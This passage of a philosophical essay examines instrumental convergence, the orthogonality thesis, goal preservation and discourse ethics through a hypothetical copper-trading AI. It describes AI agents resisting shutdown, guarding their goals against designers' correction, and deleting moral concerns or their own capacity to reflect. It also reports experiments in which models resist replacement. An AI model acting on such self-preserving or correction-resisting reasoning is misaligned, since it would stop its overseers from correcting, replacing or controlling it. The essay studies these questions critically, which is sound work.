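The three-in-four example is a small relative of theorems that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021 in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*. In their model, an agent moves among a finite number of states and collects a reward in each. A reward one step later counts for only a fraction γ as much, and the agent always behaves optimally. The power of a state $s$ is roughly how well an agent starting there could do, averaged over the rewards it might turn out to have:

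$$\text{Power}(s) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathrm{E}\left[V^*_R(s) - R(s)\right]$$

Here $V^*_R(s)$ is the maximum discounted reward an agent can collect from $s$ onward. The formula subtracts $R(s)$, the reward for $s$ itself, because power concerns only what the agent can still bring about. The fraction in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) explains the main results clearly. If the options available from one state include a copy of those available from another, after swapping the labels of some states, then the first state has at least as much power as the second for most reward functions. If the agent can also reach the two sets of states only through two moves, one toward each set, then the move toward the larger set is at least as likely to be optimal as the other move.

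Here, "most" means most of the possible ways of shuffling rewards among the states. For any reward function, or any probability distribution over reward functions, at least as many shufflings favor the state with more options as favor the other. Researchers usually model shutdown as a state that leads only to itself, so most shufflings favor avoiding it. Turner and colleagues conjectured that optimal agents would also tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense, but they didn't prove this.

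*Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (2021) also applies the usefulness of options to helping others. It uses an early version of the theorem to argue that having choices is probably useful to an agent whose goals are unknown, so a machine could try to help such an agent by giving it more choices.

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, asks what a superintelligent agent called Sia would do if her desires were a random sample from all possible desires. Gallow assumes that:

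- Sia maximizes expected utility.
- We expect her to want no possible world more than any other.
- Her desire for each world is as likely to exceed the average by a given amount as to fall short by it.
- How much she wants one world tells us nothing about how much she wants another.

Sia can also care about the choice itself. For example, she might prefer not to interrupt her calculations in order to conquer anybody.

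Under these assumptions, whenever Sia makes a one-off choice between two acts, each is equally likely to be the better one. The three-in-four result therefore depends on Sia being able to choose again later. If staying on led to a random draw between copper, tin and zinc, Sia would be as likely to prefer shutdown as staying on.

In *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow does find three biases. Sia is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less up to chance (given three or more acts and normally distributed desires), acts that preserve her desires, and acts that give her more choices later. Gallow finds no general bias toward survival, self-improvement, technology or resources. In one example of the bias against chance, Sia's probabilities of choosing three acts are 38%, 33% and 29%, so the bias isn't large. The biases can also conflict. Gallow notes that an act that gives Sia more choices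 later also makes the future less predictable.

However, the even odds between two acts can mislead. In the trading example, the system prefers each of copper, tin and zinc to shutdown in exactly half of the rankings, yet staying on is the first step of the best plan in three quarters of them. Desires for different worlds are also unlikely to be independent, since an agent that wants a world with a million paperclips probably likes one with a million and one about as much.

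In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) makes weaker assumptions about desires. His agent also maximizes expected utility, and it faces a finite decision tree with at least three possible outcomes. He assumes that the agent's goals are equally likely to favor any outcome, that any pattern of preferences is possible, and that the agent prefers some outcomes to others. An agent's power is the set of probability distributions over outcomes that it can bring about.

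Tarsney proves that if one option offers everything a second option does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose the first. If the first option extends what the agent can do in every direction, the agent will choose it with probability 1. Survival roughly fits the first result, because a destroyed agent can't affect anything, while a surviving agent could usually get the same outcome by doing nothing.

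A drive that appears with probability 1 has a different source from a constitutive aim, though the two look much alike. The agent wants the wider range of options because it can use them to get something it prefers. Tarsney allows that an agent with a strong enough aversion to power might refuse power, and notes that real options almost always involve tradeoffs.

His negative result is that no complete ranking of options by power can predict what agents with random goals will choose. Suppose there are four possible outcomes and two options. The first option lets the agent rule out any one outcome and gives the other three equal chances. The second lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to one half and leaves the others at one sixth each. An agent that values three of the outcomes at 1 and the fourth at 0 expects a value of 1 from the first option and 5/6 from the second. An agent that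 values one outcome at 1 and the rest at 0 expects 1/3 from the first and 1/2 from the second. So we can't say which option an agent is more likely to want without knowing something about its goals.

Tarsney thinks that instrumental convergence is most predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, which would help with almost any goal. It may predict little about how agents behave in a world of many competitors, where seeking power is risky and takes many resources. An argument about selection has to consider worlds with many competitors, at least at first.

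### From useful to catastrophic

Thorstad distinguishes three claims that people often conflate. The weakest is that power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals. A stronger claim is that a wide range of agents will pursue power. Predictions of catastrophe depend on the strongest claim, which is that these agents will pursue power to such an extent that success would permanently disempower humanity. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about states, which may seek power without destroying all their rivals if they give even modest weight to the welfare of people abroad. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, adds that arguments like Bostrom's need an account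 of what it is to promote a goal.

Thorstad argues against Turner and colleagues by replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, their theorem implies that most reward functions favor going there. If agents would go, developers could make them safe by offering them Dreamland. But perhaps a sensible agent would notice that the states in Dreamland are much alike and decline to go. In that case, the number of states doesn't predict behavior, so it can't support the prediction that agents will resist shutdown either.

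Thorstad also objects to shuffling the values an agent assigns to outcomes. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at -100. Swapping the two numbers produces a robber, but that doesn't show he could easily have become one.

This objection seems right, and it applies to the three-in-four figure too. The figure reflects how little we know about the system, not how developers or markets produce such systems. If developers copy only systems that accept shutdown, then after enough generations nearly all systems will accept it, however many other rankings are possible. If staying on helps systems spread, the drive to stay on could become almost universal. Selection can therefore add or remove a drive without affecting whether the systems are agents, whereas a lineage that lost a constitutive aim would no longer consist of agents.

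Thorstad is less convincing when he uses a chatbot as evidence. He asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up cancer research, and it refused, citing good moral reasons. But the tests of Mythos 5 suggest that a good answer is weak evidence of what a system will do.

### What the orthogonality thesis rules out

According to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so a superintelligence might want nothing except more digits of pi. The instrumental drives would be much less worrying if highly intelligent agents always had good final goals.

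Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* defends a restricted version of the orthogonality thesis, which excludes goals that are too complex to use and goals about the agent's own intelligence. He lists a Gewirth-style argument among the views he opposes. One of his arguments imagines an "oracle", an AI that accurately answers questions about the consequences of actions. Someone could connect the oracle to a less capable AI with any goal. The second AI would ask what each action would lead to and pick the best, so the pair would pursue that goal with superhuman skill. Anyone who denies the thesis would have to explain why nobody could build such a pair.

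The conflict with constitutivism is smaller than it looks. Armstrong counts a system as having goals if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting points, which makes it an agent in the thin sense. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, and deliberately leaves open whether an agent with this skill is fully rational. He uses Parfit's example of a man who doesn't care about any pain he will feel on a future Tuesday. Even if this indifference is irrational, the man might still be brilliant at planning.

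A constitutivist can therefore accept the thesis for goal-directed systems and deny it only for reflective agents. Velleman, for example, could say that all reflective agents share at least one aim, so their aims can't vary completely freely. But the claim that moral norms *bind* all reflective agents doesn't require any limit on their aims, because a norm can bind an agent with any goal. Only the claim that reflective agents can't have terrible final goals would require a serious limit, and humans are strong evidence against that claim because, as Armstrong notes, they include both saints and serial killers.

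Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the usual case for fearing superintelligence relies on two different kinds of intelligence. Instrumental intelligence finds good means to a given goal. A program can be superhuman at Go and still be harmless, because it never considers anything beyond the board. To become dangerous, it would have to realize that it could win by bribing its opponent, or that it can't win if somebody turns it off. That takes general intelligence, which includes the ability to reconsider what is relevant. But a program with general intelligence should also be able to ask whether some things matter more than winning, or whether it is better to keep a promise than to break it. Müller and Cannon think it would be arbitrary to suppose that the program can think about bribery and being turned off but not about these moral questions.

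Häggström (2021) replies in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* that a superintelligence could have all these thoughts but would assess them by its current goal. If a paperclip maximizer wondered whether to care about ecosystems instead, it would ask which choice leads to more paperclips, and usually keep its goal. It might switch if a more powerful AI threatened to destroy every paperclip it found, but offered to maintain a heap of 10^17 of them in return for the change. Even then, it would switch for the sake of paperclips. Häggström concludes that all of this reasoning, including that about goals, is instrumental.

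Müller and Cannon differ from Häggström on the standard by which an agent judges its own final goals. They make it plausible that a very capable AI could question those goals, but they don't provide a standard for judging them. Häggström's standard is the agent's current goal. He admits that this is somewhat circular, because it assumes that stable final goals are possible. He also allows an exception if there are objective moral truths that any sufficiently intelligent agent would discover and have to act on.

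Häggström's standard may also not determine what an agent should do when its goals conflict and it has no settled way of ranking them. Constitutivists try to supply a standard for this situation. But the standards they have most plausibly derived are coherence and taking effective means to one's ends, and a paperclip maximizer could meet both very well.

Dung separates moral understanding from moral motivation. A superintelligence might write excellent ethics papers without caring about their recommendations. Internalists hold that nobody can sincerely judge that an act is wrong without having some motivation to avoid it. Dung replies that this view only limits what counts as a sincere moral judgment. If a superintelligence said that killing is wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, internalism would imply that it hadn't made a sincere moral judgment, but that wouldn't make it any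 less dangerous.

The same reply works against a constitutivist who denies that the orthogonality thesis holds for reflective agents. Even if no reflective agent could have maximizing paperclips as its only final goal, a system that isn't a reflective agent still could, and it would be just as dangerous.

Dung thinks a real challenge to the orthogonality thesis would have to show that a system needs certain goals to have or learn certain abilities. The best candidate he discusses is Railton's suggestion that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to moral considerations may depend on each other. Evidence from reinforcement learning, in which systems learn by trying to increase a reward, mostly suggests that abilities don't require particular goals. Developers can train a system to pursue almost any reward, and some game-playing programs have learned to go in circles indefinitely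 because this earns points.

Dung leaves open whether the same is true of the much broader abilities a superintelligence would need. If Railton is right, selection for general competence would also tend to favor some sensitivity to moral considerations. Such sensitivity in the copper trader would probably help its small rival more than a proof that moral norms bind the trader.

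## Agents that can rewrite their own values

If selection gave the copper trader some sensitivity to its rivals' interests, the trader might still be able to delete that sensitivity. People can't delete their own motives. Someone who envies a friend can refuse to act on the envy, or stay away from the friend, and still wake up envious the next day. Korsgaard and Velleman both had such people in mind, so it isn't obvious how much of their theories applies to agents that can change their motives at will.

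*Constitutive Components for Human-Like Autonomous Artificial Intelligence* (2025) counts the ability to restructure one's own goals as necessary for human-level autonomy, because a system built around one reward structure may later have to adapt to new values or social norms. A software agent could also copy itself, merge with another system or split in two. Suppose the trader is torn between profit and concern for small firms. It could make two copies, each with only one of these motives. Each copy would be perfectly unified, but the conflict would be just as strong between the two agents. If the copies merged again, on Korsgaard's view the merged trader would have to settle the conflict on principle. So what unity requires depends on where one agent ends and another begins, and these agents can change that boundary.

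### Judging the future by present or future goals

Omohundro and Bostrom expect agents to protect their goals. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, proved that this depends on how the agent evaluates the future. At every step, their agent acts on the world and also chooses the utility function it will have at the next step. A utility function scores what has happened so far from 0 to 1, and γ discounts later scores, as it does in the model by Turner and colleagues. The agent could evaluate its options in either of two ways:

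$$V_{\text{present}} = \mathrm{E}\left[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma^{\,k-t}\,u_t(h_k)\right]$$

$$V_{\text{future}} = \mathrm{E}\left[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma^{\,k-t}\,u_{k+1}(h_k)\right]$$

Here $h_k$ is everything that has happened up to step $k$. With the present formula, the agent scores all later steps by its current function, $u_t$, and takes into account that an edited agent will behave differently. With the future formula, it scores each step by whatever function it will have chosen by then.

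Suppose a trader's utility each month is the share of its promises that it keeps. It can keep at most 80%, and γ is 0.9. It can either retain this utility function permanently or switch to one that always equals 1. If it switches, it still keeps 80% of its promises this month, but after that it has no reason to try, so it keeps only 10%, by luck.

| | Keep the goal | Switch |
|---|---|---|
| Value by the present function | 0.8 / (1 − 0.9) = 8 | 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1 / (1 − 0.9) = 1.7 |
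| Value by the future function | 8 | 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10 |

An agent that uses the present formula therefore keeps its goal, while one that uses the future formula switches. Everitt and colleagues prove that both results hold generally. For an agent that uses the future formula, switching to a utility function that always equals 1 is optimal. If an agent starts out optimal by the present formula, any later version of itself that it chooses will act equally well by the original function. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had reached a similar conclusion, but its argument assumed that the agent changes itself only when this is strictly better than staying the same.

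The agent also has to foresee what an edit will do. Everitt and colleagues show that an agent that ignores how edits change its later behavior is indifferent between editing and not editing, so it might ruin itself by accident.

The result holds whether or not the goal is a good one. The numbers could be exactly the same for a trader that values monthly profit instead of kept promises, and it would protect that goal just as firmly. It would also resist correction by designers who noticed that they had given it the wrong goal.

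Language models don't come with an explicit utility function, so it is unclear how much of this applies to them. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) let six models rewrite their own system prompts, the standing instructions that a model reads before a conversation. Each run began with an empty prompt, and the model could test new versions on itself until it decided to stop. Across 54 runs, honesty, clarity and curiosity recurred among the values that the models wrote down, even in one run with more than 100 revisions. But the models couldn't edit the training that presumably produced those values, and Stroganov measured the content of the prompts rather than the models' behavior.

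Values that come only from instructions seem to be less stable. *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen, 2026) describes an experiment in which coding agents were given short value statements and improved their programs over many sessions. When the statements were fixed, a randomly chosen run that favored openness to change outscored a randomly chosen run that favored conservation about 79% of the time, excluding ties. When the agents could revise their own values, the performance gaps narrowed, because agents given the best-performing values did worse and agents given the worst-performing values did better. Agents that treated their assigned values as goals to protect would presumably have left them unchanged.

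### Whether dropping a goal is irrational

In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler challenge goal preservation with a different argument. They distinguish means-rationality, which concerns taking the means to one's current goals, from ends-rationality, which concerns the goals themselves. They argue that an agent can abandon a goal without ever violating means-rationality.

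In an online discussion of Southan, Ward and Semler's *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, a critic simplifies one of the paper's examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days. She knows she will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button on the first day. She paints all day without pressing the button, then stops painting on the second day. Southan, Ward and Semler would say that she never fails to take the means to a goal she has, because she no longer has the goal when she stops painting.

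The critic answers that Marian is irrational when she decides not to press the button, because at that moment she still wants the wall to be blue, and keeping that goal is a necessary means to getting the wall painted. The paper addresses this objection by arguing that means-rationality allows an agent to set itself up to fail at a goal it will no longer have when it fails.

The critic seems to be right, because the instrumental principle concerns the means an agent takes now, whether or not the resulting failure will bother anyone later. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) mentions the suggestion that some tendency to take the means is part of what it is to intend or desire something. If so, someone who would let a goal go for no reason hardly has that goal. And even if Marian were rational at every moment, she might still be irrational over the two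 days as a whole. Andreou (2023) discusses Tenenbaum's view that an agent can be irrational over a period without being irrational at any moment within it.

Southan argues only that dropping a goal wouldn't be a mistake in means-rationality, a narrower claim than the paper's title may suggest. Southan agrees that keeping a goal usually helps an agent achieve it, and doesn't predict that AI systems will drop their goals.

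Constitutivists have derived the instrumental principle more convincingly than any other norm, but its implications are discouraging for constitutivism either way. If Southan, Ward and Semler are right, the principle allows an agent to abandon any goal, including a moral one. If their critics are right, it requires a ruthless agent to stay ruthless, at least when nothing else the agent wants gives it a reason to change.

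### Reconciling, deleting and simplifying

Suppose that the trader hasn't settled how much its concern for small firms should count against profit, and that it wants to stop being torn. It could become unified in three ways:

- Reconcile the motives under a principle. It decides to seek profit only on terms that small firms could accept. It delivers the copper, gives up the extra $300,000, and still feels the pull of both motives.
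- Delete the inconvenient motive. It removes its concern for small firms, sells to the other buyer, and no longer has a conflict.
- Simplify itself until it is easy to understand. It removes whatever makes its conduct hard to explain, including motives that conflict with nothing, such as curiosity about metals it doesn't trade. What remains fits on one line: take the more profitable deal.

The trader that deletes its concern technically meets Korsgaard's standard, because it chooses by a principle and has no remaining motive that conflicts with it. The trader that simplifies itself does very well by Velleman's standard, as the ruthless trader did. Neither has become morally better, and neither gives the rival its copper.

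Korsgaard could object to the way these traders became unified. Each trader is like one of Plato's cities that exiles half its citizens. The city may be peaceful afterward, but it hasn't found a way to govern them. If the profit motive alone brought about the deletion, then one part of the trader imposed it on the rest, and the trader as a whole never decided on it.

This criticism is fair if the trader deletes the concern hastily. But states can amend their constitutions by their own procedures, and the trader could likewise weigh both motives carefully and conclude that it should delete one. The criticism also applies only to the trader that made the edit. Copies made afterward never had the concern, so they haven't exiled anything, and competition could fill a market with them.

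Velleman could reply that an edit has to make sense in light of the agent's current motives. A devoted father would find it hard to make sense of taking a pill that made him indifferent to his children, and a trader that really cared about small firms would find it strange to delete that concern. This reply works well for deep concerns, but a trader that regarded its concern as a nuisance left over from training could easily explain deleting it.

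Everitt and colleagues' result helps make Velleman's reply more precise. Suppose the trader has settled on counting each dollar a small firm loses as half a dollar of its own, and its rival would lose $1 million without the copper. Breaking the promise is then worth $300,000 − $500,000, or −$200,000, so the trader delivers. Deleting its concern for small firms would only lead it to make a choice later that it now thinks is worse. If it instead counted each dollar the rival loses as 20 cents, it would break the promise without needing to delete anything. A trader with settled weights therefore gains nothing from deletion except some time saved on deliberation.

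Deleting its concern for small firms would still help the trader make money. But *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) points out, in discussing self-preservation, that something can serve one of an agent's goals without serving its goals as a whole. The trader also cares about small firms, so making more money isn't enough to justify the edit.

This is the best defense against deletion, but only an agent that has already decided how much its concern matters can use it. Korsgaard's theory was supposed to tell agents how to decide that. A bully who has decided that his cruelty matters a lot can use the same defense against becoming kinder.

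Heylighen gives a more practical reason not to delete or simplify values. He thinks having many values keeps an intelligent system adaptive in an unpredictable world, so a superintelligence wouldn't treat the variety as an imperfection to eliminate. The simplified trader might well do badly if the market changed. But this is a reason to have many motives, not necessarily kind ones. The trader could also archive its concern for small firms and restore it if that concern became profitable.

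### Deleting the ability to reflect

An agent could go further and remove its ability to question its goals. Goal preservation can encourage this. Everitt and colleagues note that an agent designed to keep learning what its utility function should be will want to modify itself to stop learning if it judges the future by its present function. The same seems to hold for reflection. If reflecting might lead the trader to give up profit, the ability to reflect is a risk to its present goal. An honest trader might also remove its ability to reflect, to make sure it stays honest.

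The trader's decision to edit out its ability to ask for reasons is still an action governed by the norms of agency. Ferrero's point that weighing whether to be an agent is itself an exercise of agency applies here. After the edit, what is left can't ask for reasons and, if Silverstein is right, doesn't have any. The edit is therefore the trader's last act under those norms and also a way to escape them. People can do something similar for a few hours by taking a sleeping pill. If a driver takes one at the wheel, we blame him for taking it, even though he isn't acting when the car leaves the road. Unlike the edited trader, he will wake up and have to answer for what he did.

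Whether the norms forbid the edit depends on the account. The instrumental principle allows it if the successor will serve the trader's goals at least as well. By Velleman's standard, the edit could make sense for a trader that sees itself as a device for making money. Korsgaard could object by adapting Kant's argument that someone who kills herself to escape her troubles uses herself as a mere means. On her view, profit matters to the trader only because the trader, a reflective being, matters to itself, so the edit would destroy the source of profit's value to get more profit. Even her more modest claim about the value we place on ourselves would give the trader some reason to hesitate.

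But the trader needs to ignore that reason only once. Suppose that in each generation 1% of reflective lineages edit out their reflection and nobody ever restores it. Even if the edit has no effect on fitness, only about 5% of the lineages will still be reflective after 300 generations.

The loss could also be too gradual to involve a last act. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) describes agents that can modify what they are able to represent, how they update, or which edits they accept. Such an agent can keep performing well in the short term while becoming harder to correct. The trader might stop tracking which of its rivals are close to bankruptcy, because this rarely helps to predict prices. Later it might stop storing complaints that it no longer has the information to assess. Both edits are sensible, and neither is a decision to give up reflection.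 But a trader that has made enough such edits can't ask whether its rival's ruin counts against a deal, and it would be hard to say which edit broke a norm.

### Petersen's argument from blurred selves

The philosopher Steve Petersen thinks that the ability to copy and merge could make artificial agents more moral. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, a chapter published in 2017, argues as follows:

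1. Designers can't fully specify a complex goal in advance. Even "maximize paperclips" leaves open whether staples count, or clips too small to hold paper.
2. So a superintelligence has to learn its final goals, which it does by making its possible goals and its beliefs as coherent as it can.
3. Coherence includes coherence over time, so the agent has to plan together with its future selves.
4. Software can split, merge and copy itself, so there is no sharp line between an agent's future self and a descendant that continues its goals. Bostrom suggests that we might individuate such agents as "teleological threads", based on their values.
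5. The thread also runs backward. The agent's designers aimed it at their goals, just as it aims its successors at its own, so it has to take the designers' goals into account when it learns what its goals are.
6. There is no sharp line between the designers' goals and those of other people either, so the agent ends up looking for coherence among everyone's goals. Petersen thinks that this plausibly just is ethical reasoning.

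Petersen illustrates step 3 with Hortense, Sharon Street's version of Parfit's man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. Hortense schedules painful surgery for a Tuesday to save a little money on the anesthetic. She knows that when Tuesday comes she will be horrified and cancel, so she has to stop herself in advance, perhaps by hiring thugs to drag her to the hospital. She seems more like two agents in conflict than one agent with odd preferences.

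Petersen puts the chance that a superintelligence will automatically be ethical at only about 30%. He also accepts that his argument wouldn't apply to simple goals. For example, if engineers could specify a paperclip exactly, by its alloy and dimensions, the agent would have nothing to learn about its goal.

Steps 1 and 2 are plausible for most goals anyone would want to give a machine. The move backward in step 5 is harder to accept. A designer's intentions are good evidence of what a vague instruction meant, but learning where its goals came from doesn't by itself give an agent a reason to share the aims behind them. Couples may know that natural selection favored traits that helped their ancestors reproduce and still choose to have few children.

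Step 6 relies too heavily on the lack of sharp lines. Red shades into orange and orange into yellow, but red and yellow are still different colors. If threads shade into one another, an agent could reasonably give other agents' goals less weight the more distant they are from its own. Under this extended form of partiality, the small rival might be distant enough to count for almost nothing. Petersen could reply that an agent still learning its goals has no fixed position from which to measure distance. But "fill this account" may be among the first goals a trading system learns, and that goal could provide a fixed position while the system learns the rest.

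*The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (Hao and Ho, 2026) reports an experiment that bears on step 4. Hao and Ho trained five open-weight models on statements about what "I" refers to, such as the model's weights, its current running process, its goal or its preferences. The statements expressed no wishes or value judgments. The researchers then told the models about an identical deployment running elsewhere and asked whether it was them. Without this training, the models said yes less than 1% of the time. Models that identified with their weights said yes 70% of the time, compared with 80% for a goal, 83% for preferences, and 0% for a running process.

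The models also had to say whether a maintainer could shut them down, delete their parameters and give their work to a substitute. When the substitute was an identical copy, models that identified with their weights approved 74% of the time, compared with 47% for untrained models. When it was an unrelated system, they approved 18% of the time, compared with 58% for untrained models. Part of this reluctance probably arises because, by their definition of themselves, replacement by an unrelated system would end their existence. Hao and Ho also report that models with a self that could exist in several copies, when given control over a successor, tend to build it as a continuation of themselves.

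These results support Petersen's claim that software can treat its copies as itself, but they give no evidence that concern spreads to everyone. They also come from answers to short scenarios in which the copies weren't competing for anything.

Suppose the copper trader makes an exact copy of itself, and both are free to take the same contract. The original would make $300,000 from it, and the copy, which has a ship nearby, would make $400,000. If they pay into a shared account, the original leaves the contract to the copy. If each trader's goal is to fill its own account, the original takes the contract. It can do this even if it accepts that there is no deep fact about which of them is the "real" continuation of the earlier trader, because its goal refers to an account and not to a self.

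Petersen could say that the two traders have the same designers and history, so coherence should lead them to a joint plan. But human siblings also have a common origin and still fight over inheritances. If owners give more computing power to whichever copy has the larger balance, copies that take such contracts for themselves will tend to spread. If owners reward the combined total, copies that share with each other will do better, but the small rival gains nothing from their sharing.

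## Norms presupposed by communication and argument

In the accounts discussed so far, philosophers start from a single agent and then try to show that it has to consider others. Karl-Otto Apel and Jürgen Habermas, the German philosophers who developed discourse ethics from the 1970s on, started from people arguing with one another. Korsgaard needed a separate argument that reasons are public, but someone who argues is already offering reasons to somebody else. If arguing presupposes norms, those norms might bind the copper trader as soon as it tries to justify selling the rival's copper to another buyer.

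### What arguers take for granted

Suppose the trader tells the rival that it was entitled to cancel the shipment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* explains that, for Habermas, a speaker makes three claims with every such utterance: that what the speaker says is true, that it is right by the norms of the situation, and that the speaker is sincere. The speaker also guarantees, usually without saying so, that it could give reasons if the hearer asked. If the hearer rejects one of the claims, the two can try to settle the matter by reasons alone, and Habermas reserves the word "discourse" for this.

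He took his examples of the rules of discourse from the legal philosopher Robert Alexy:

1. Anyone who can speak and act may take part.
2. Everyone may question any assertion, introduce any assertion, and express their attitudes, desires and needs.
3. Nobody may use coercion, inside or outside the discussion, to keep a speaker from exercising these rights.

Habermas also includes a rule of sincerity, which requires participants to assert only what they believe, and a rule that they justify their assertions when asked or explain why they won't.

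Apel and Habermas look for performative contradictions to show that arguers already accept such rules. According to *Discourse Ethics beyond Apel and Habermas. A Realistic Relaunch*, a performative contradiction is a conflict between what a speaker claims and something the speaker has to presuppose for the claim to count as valid. The standard example is "It is raining but I don't believe it." Both halves could be true, but asserting the first half presents the speaker as believing it. One of Habermas's examples is a group that reports silencing everyone who objected to a norm and thereby convincing itself that the norm was justified. Silencing people can produce agreement, but the group can't present the silencing as a way of finding out that the norm was justified.

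Apel thought that this method gave ethics an ultimate justification, because anyone who argues against the rules relies on them. Habermas thought it could identify the rules but not justify them. *Normativität und Geschichte* (Rapic 2019) describes how he came to regard an ultimate justification of ethics as impossible. Even on Apel's version, the rules apply only to those who argue, much as Ferrero's defense of constitutivism applies to those who ask for reasons.

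### The step to a moral principle

Habermas uses two principles to connect the rules of discourse to conduct such as keeping promises, which those rules don't mention. Under the discourse principle (D), a norm can claim validity only if it "could meet with the agreement of all those concerned" as participants in a practical discourse (Habermas 1998). Under the more specific principle of universalization (U), a norm is valid only if everyone affected can accept the consequences that its general observance is likely to have for everyone's interests, and prefers them to those of the known alternatives.

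If (U) is correct, the trader has to deliver. Small firms couldn't accept a norm that let large firms break any promise the small ones can't enforce. The trader could reach the same conclusion by itself with Kant's test, but Habermas wants an actual discussion that includes the small firms, because people should be able to criticize one another's accounts of their interests.

In 1983 Habermas proposed to derive (U) from the rules of discourse and a weak idea of what justifying a norm involves. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, none of his critics and almost none of his followers think the derivation works. Habermas gradually retreated, first adding stronger premises and later presenting (U) as a hypothesis that best explains the moral point of view. Seyla Benhabib suggested dropping (U) and supporting (D) with two moral premises, universal respect and egalitarian reciprocity.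 Her version makes the argument's moral assumptions explicit, but anyone who accepts them already accepts a good deal of morality, so the thin-basis problem arises for accounts based on argument as well as those based on action.

Christopher McMahon raised another problem with requiring real discussion. If a norm is valid only while everyone affected jointly judges it to be, an agent that deviates from it makes it invalid, so nobody can violate a valid norm. Habermas can avoid this by asking what people *could* accept under good conditions. But then a careful person could work out the answer alone, which makes it unclear why the discussion has to take place.

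### Talking, bargaining and refusing

Even if arguers must respect Alexy's rules, the rules protect people only as participants in a discussion. The trader can invite the rival to object, answer every objection without threats or lies, and then sell the copper elsewhere. Similarly, a judge can hear both parties fairly and rule against one. The rules also don't settle which moral view is correct, since an egoist can state his view openly and let everyone attack it. In physics, too, anyone may question any result, but the fact that everyone could accept a result doesn't make it true.

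A defender could answer that discussing what to do is pointless unless the participants intend to act on the outcome. A trader that has already signed with the other buyer is only pretending to ask whether it should. This seems right, and it extends the requirement of sincerity some way from speech to action. A trader that argues in good faith is committed to delivering if it concludes that it ought to, but not if it sincerely reaches the opposite conclusion. Habermas needs a stronger link between speech and action, because his theory depends on speech creating commitments that govern what people do afterward. Joseph Heath objects that a hearer can understand a claim about what is right without accepting any reason to act on it.

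Most of what traders say to one another isn't argument. Habermas contrasts communicative action, in which people coordinate by agreeing on reasons, with strategic action, in which they try to influence one another to get what they want. A buyer who offers a trader an extra $300 a tonne doesn't claim that the trader ought to accept. A bargainer needs the other side to understand the offer and believe it is genuine, but doesn't need to give everyone a hearing. Bargainers can hardly avoid putting pressure on the other side, since the usual alternative to a deal is to walk away.

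Habermas himself described markets as "norm-free", because prices coordinate what people do without anyone having to convince anyone else. Hans Joas and others object that every part of social life contains many types of action. This objection is a good one for firms with human staff, who gossip, complain and do each other favors. But a market made up only of automated trading systems could fit Habermas's description better than any human market does.

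The trader could also decline to argue. Habermas replied that skeptics who refuse to argue still can't give up communicating, short of suicide or serious mental illness, since people become who they are through language and modern societies have no substitute for it. He claims only a weak necessity for this, because it rests on contingent facts about creatures like us. Copies of an AI system could coordinate by reading the same memory, without persuading one another of anything.

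The trader might also refuse selectively, arguing with its owner about strategy but never answering the rival's messages. If it claimed to have justified the sale to everyone concerned, leaving out the rival would break Alexy's first rule, but it can sell copper without making that claim.

### Sincerity as an engineering standard

Engineers once tried to make sincerity part of the definition of a message. In the early 1990s, American researchers developed the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language (KQML) so that programs from different teams could exchange information and requests. The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), a standards body, later produced a rival language. Both languages drew on speech act theory, which holds that saying something is a way of doing something, and defined messages partly by what the sender and receiver believe and want.

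Kibble's *Communication Breakdown?* describes how this works in FIPA's language. Every type of message has preconditions and an intended effect. A program may *inform* another that the copper has shipped only if it believes this itself, and the intended effect is that the receiver comes to believe it too. A program that lies therefore violates the definition of the message it sends, much as someone who moves a rook diagonally breaks the rules of chess. However, the message still arrives, and the receiver may believe it.

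The computer scientist Munindar Singh argued in 1998 that nobody could enforce definitions like these. A standard is useful only if outsiders can test whether a program complies with it. Outsiders can read the messages, but they can't tell what another company's program believes, and may not know whether it has anything that counts as a belief. Kibble adds that the programs have the same difficulty, because an autonomous agent can never be certain that another agent meets the preconditions for what it says. In its own documents, FIPA called working directly from the definitions "an extremely ambitious undertaking" and advised developers to rely on fixed scripts for common exchanges.

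Singh proposed defining messages by the public commitments they create, which he modeled on Habermas's three claims. A program that informs another of something commits itself to the content being true, to believing it, and to being justified in sending it. The commitment to belief is as hard to check as before, but anyone with a record of the messages can compare the claim about the copper with what is on the ship.

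Kibble objects that Singh's language has no message for challenging or defending a claim, so it leaves out the exchange of reasons that Habermas cared about most. This may not matter much to the small rival, which just wants copper. Public commitments make violations visible, but they don't ensure that anyone acts on them. In the original example, a public record would let others find out about the broken promise, but the rival still couldn't afford to sue.

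### Whether language models take part in discourse

Monti (2026), in *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models*, argues that language models aren't full communicative agents in Habermas's sense, even though they can argue about anything. That ability makes them look like much better candidates for discourse than programs of the FIPA era, which could send only a few types of message.

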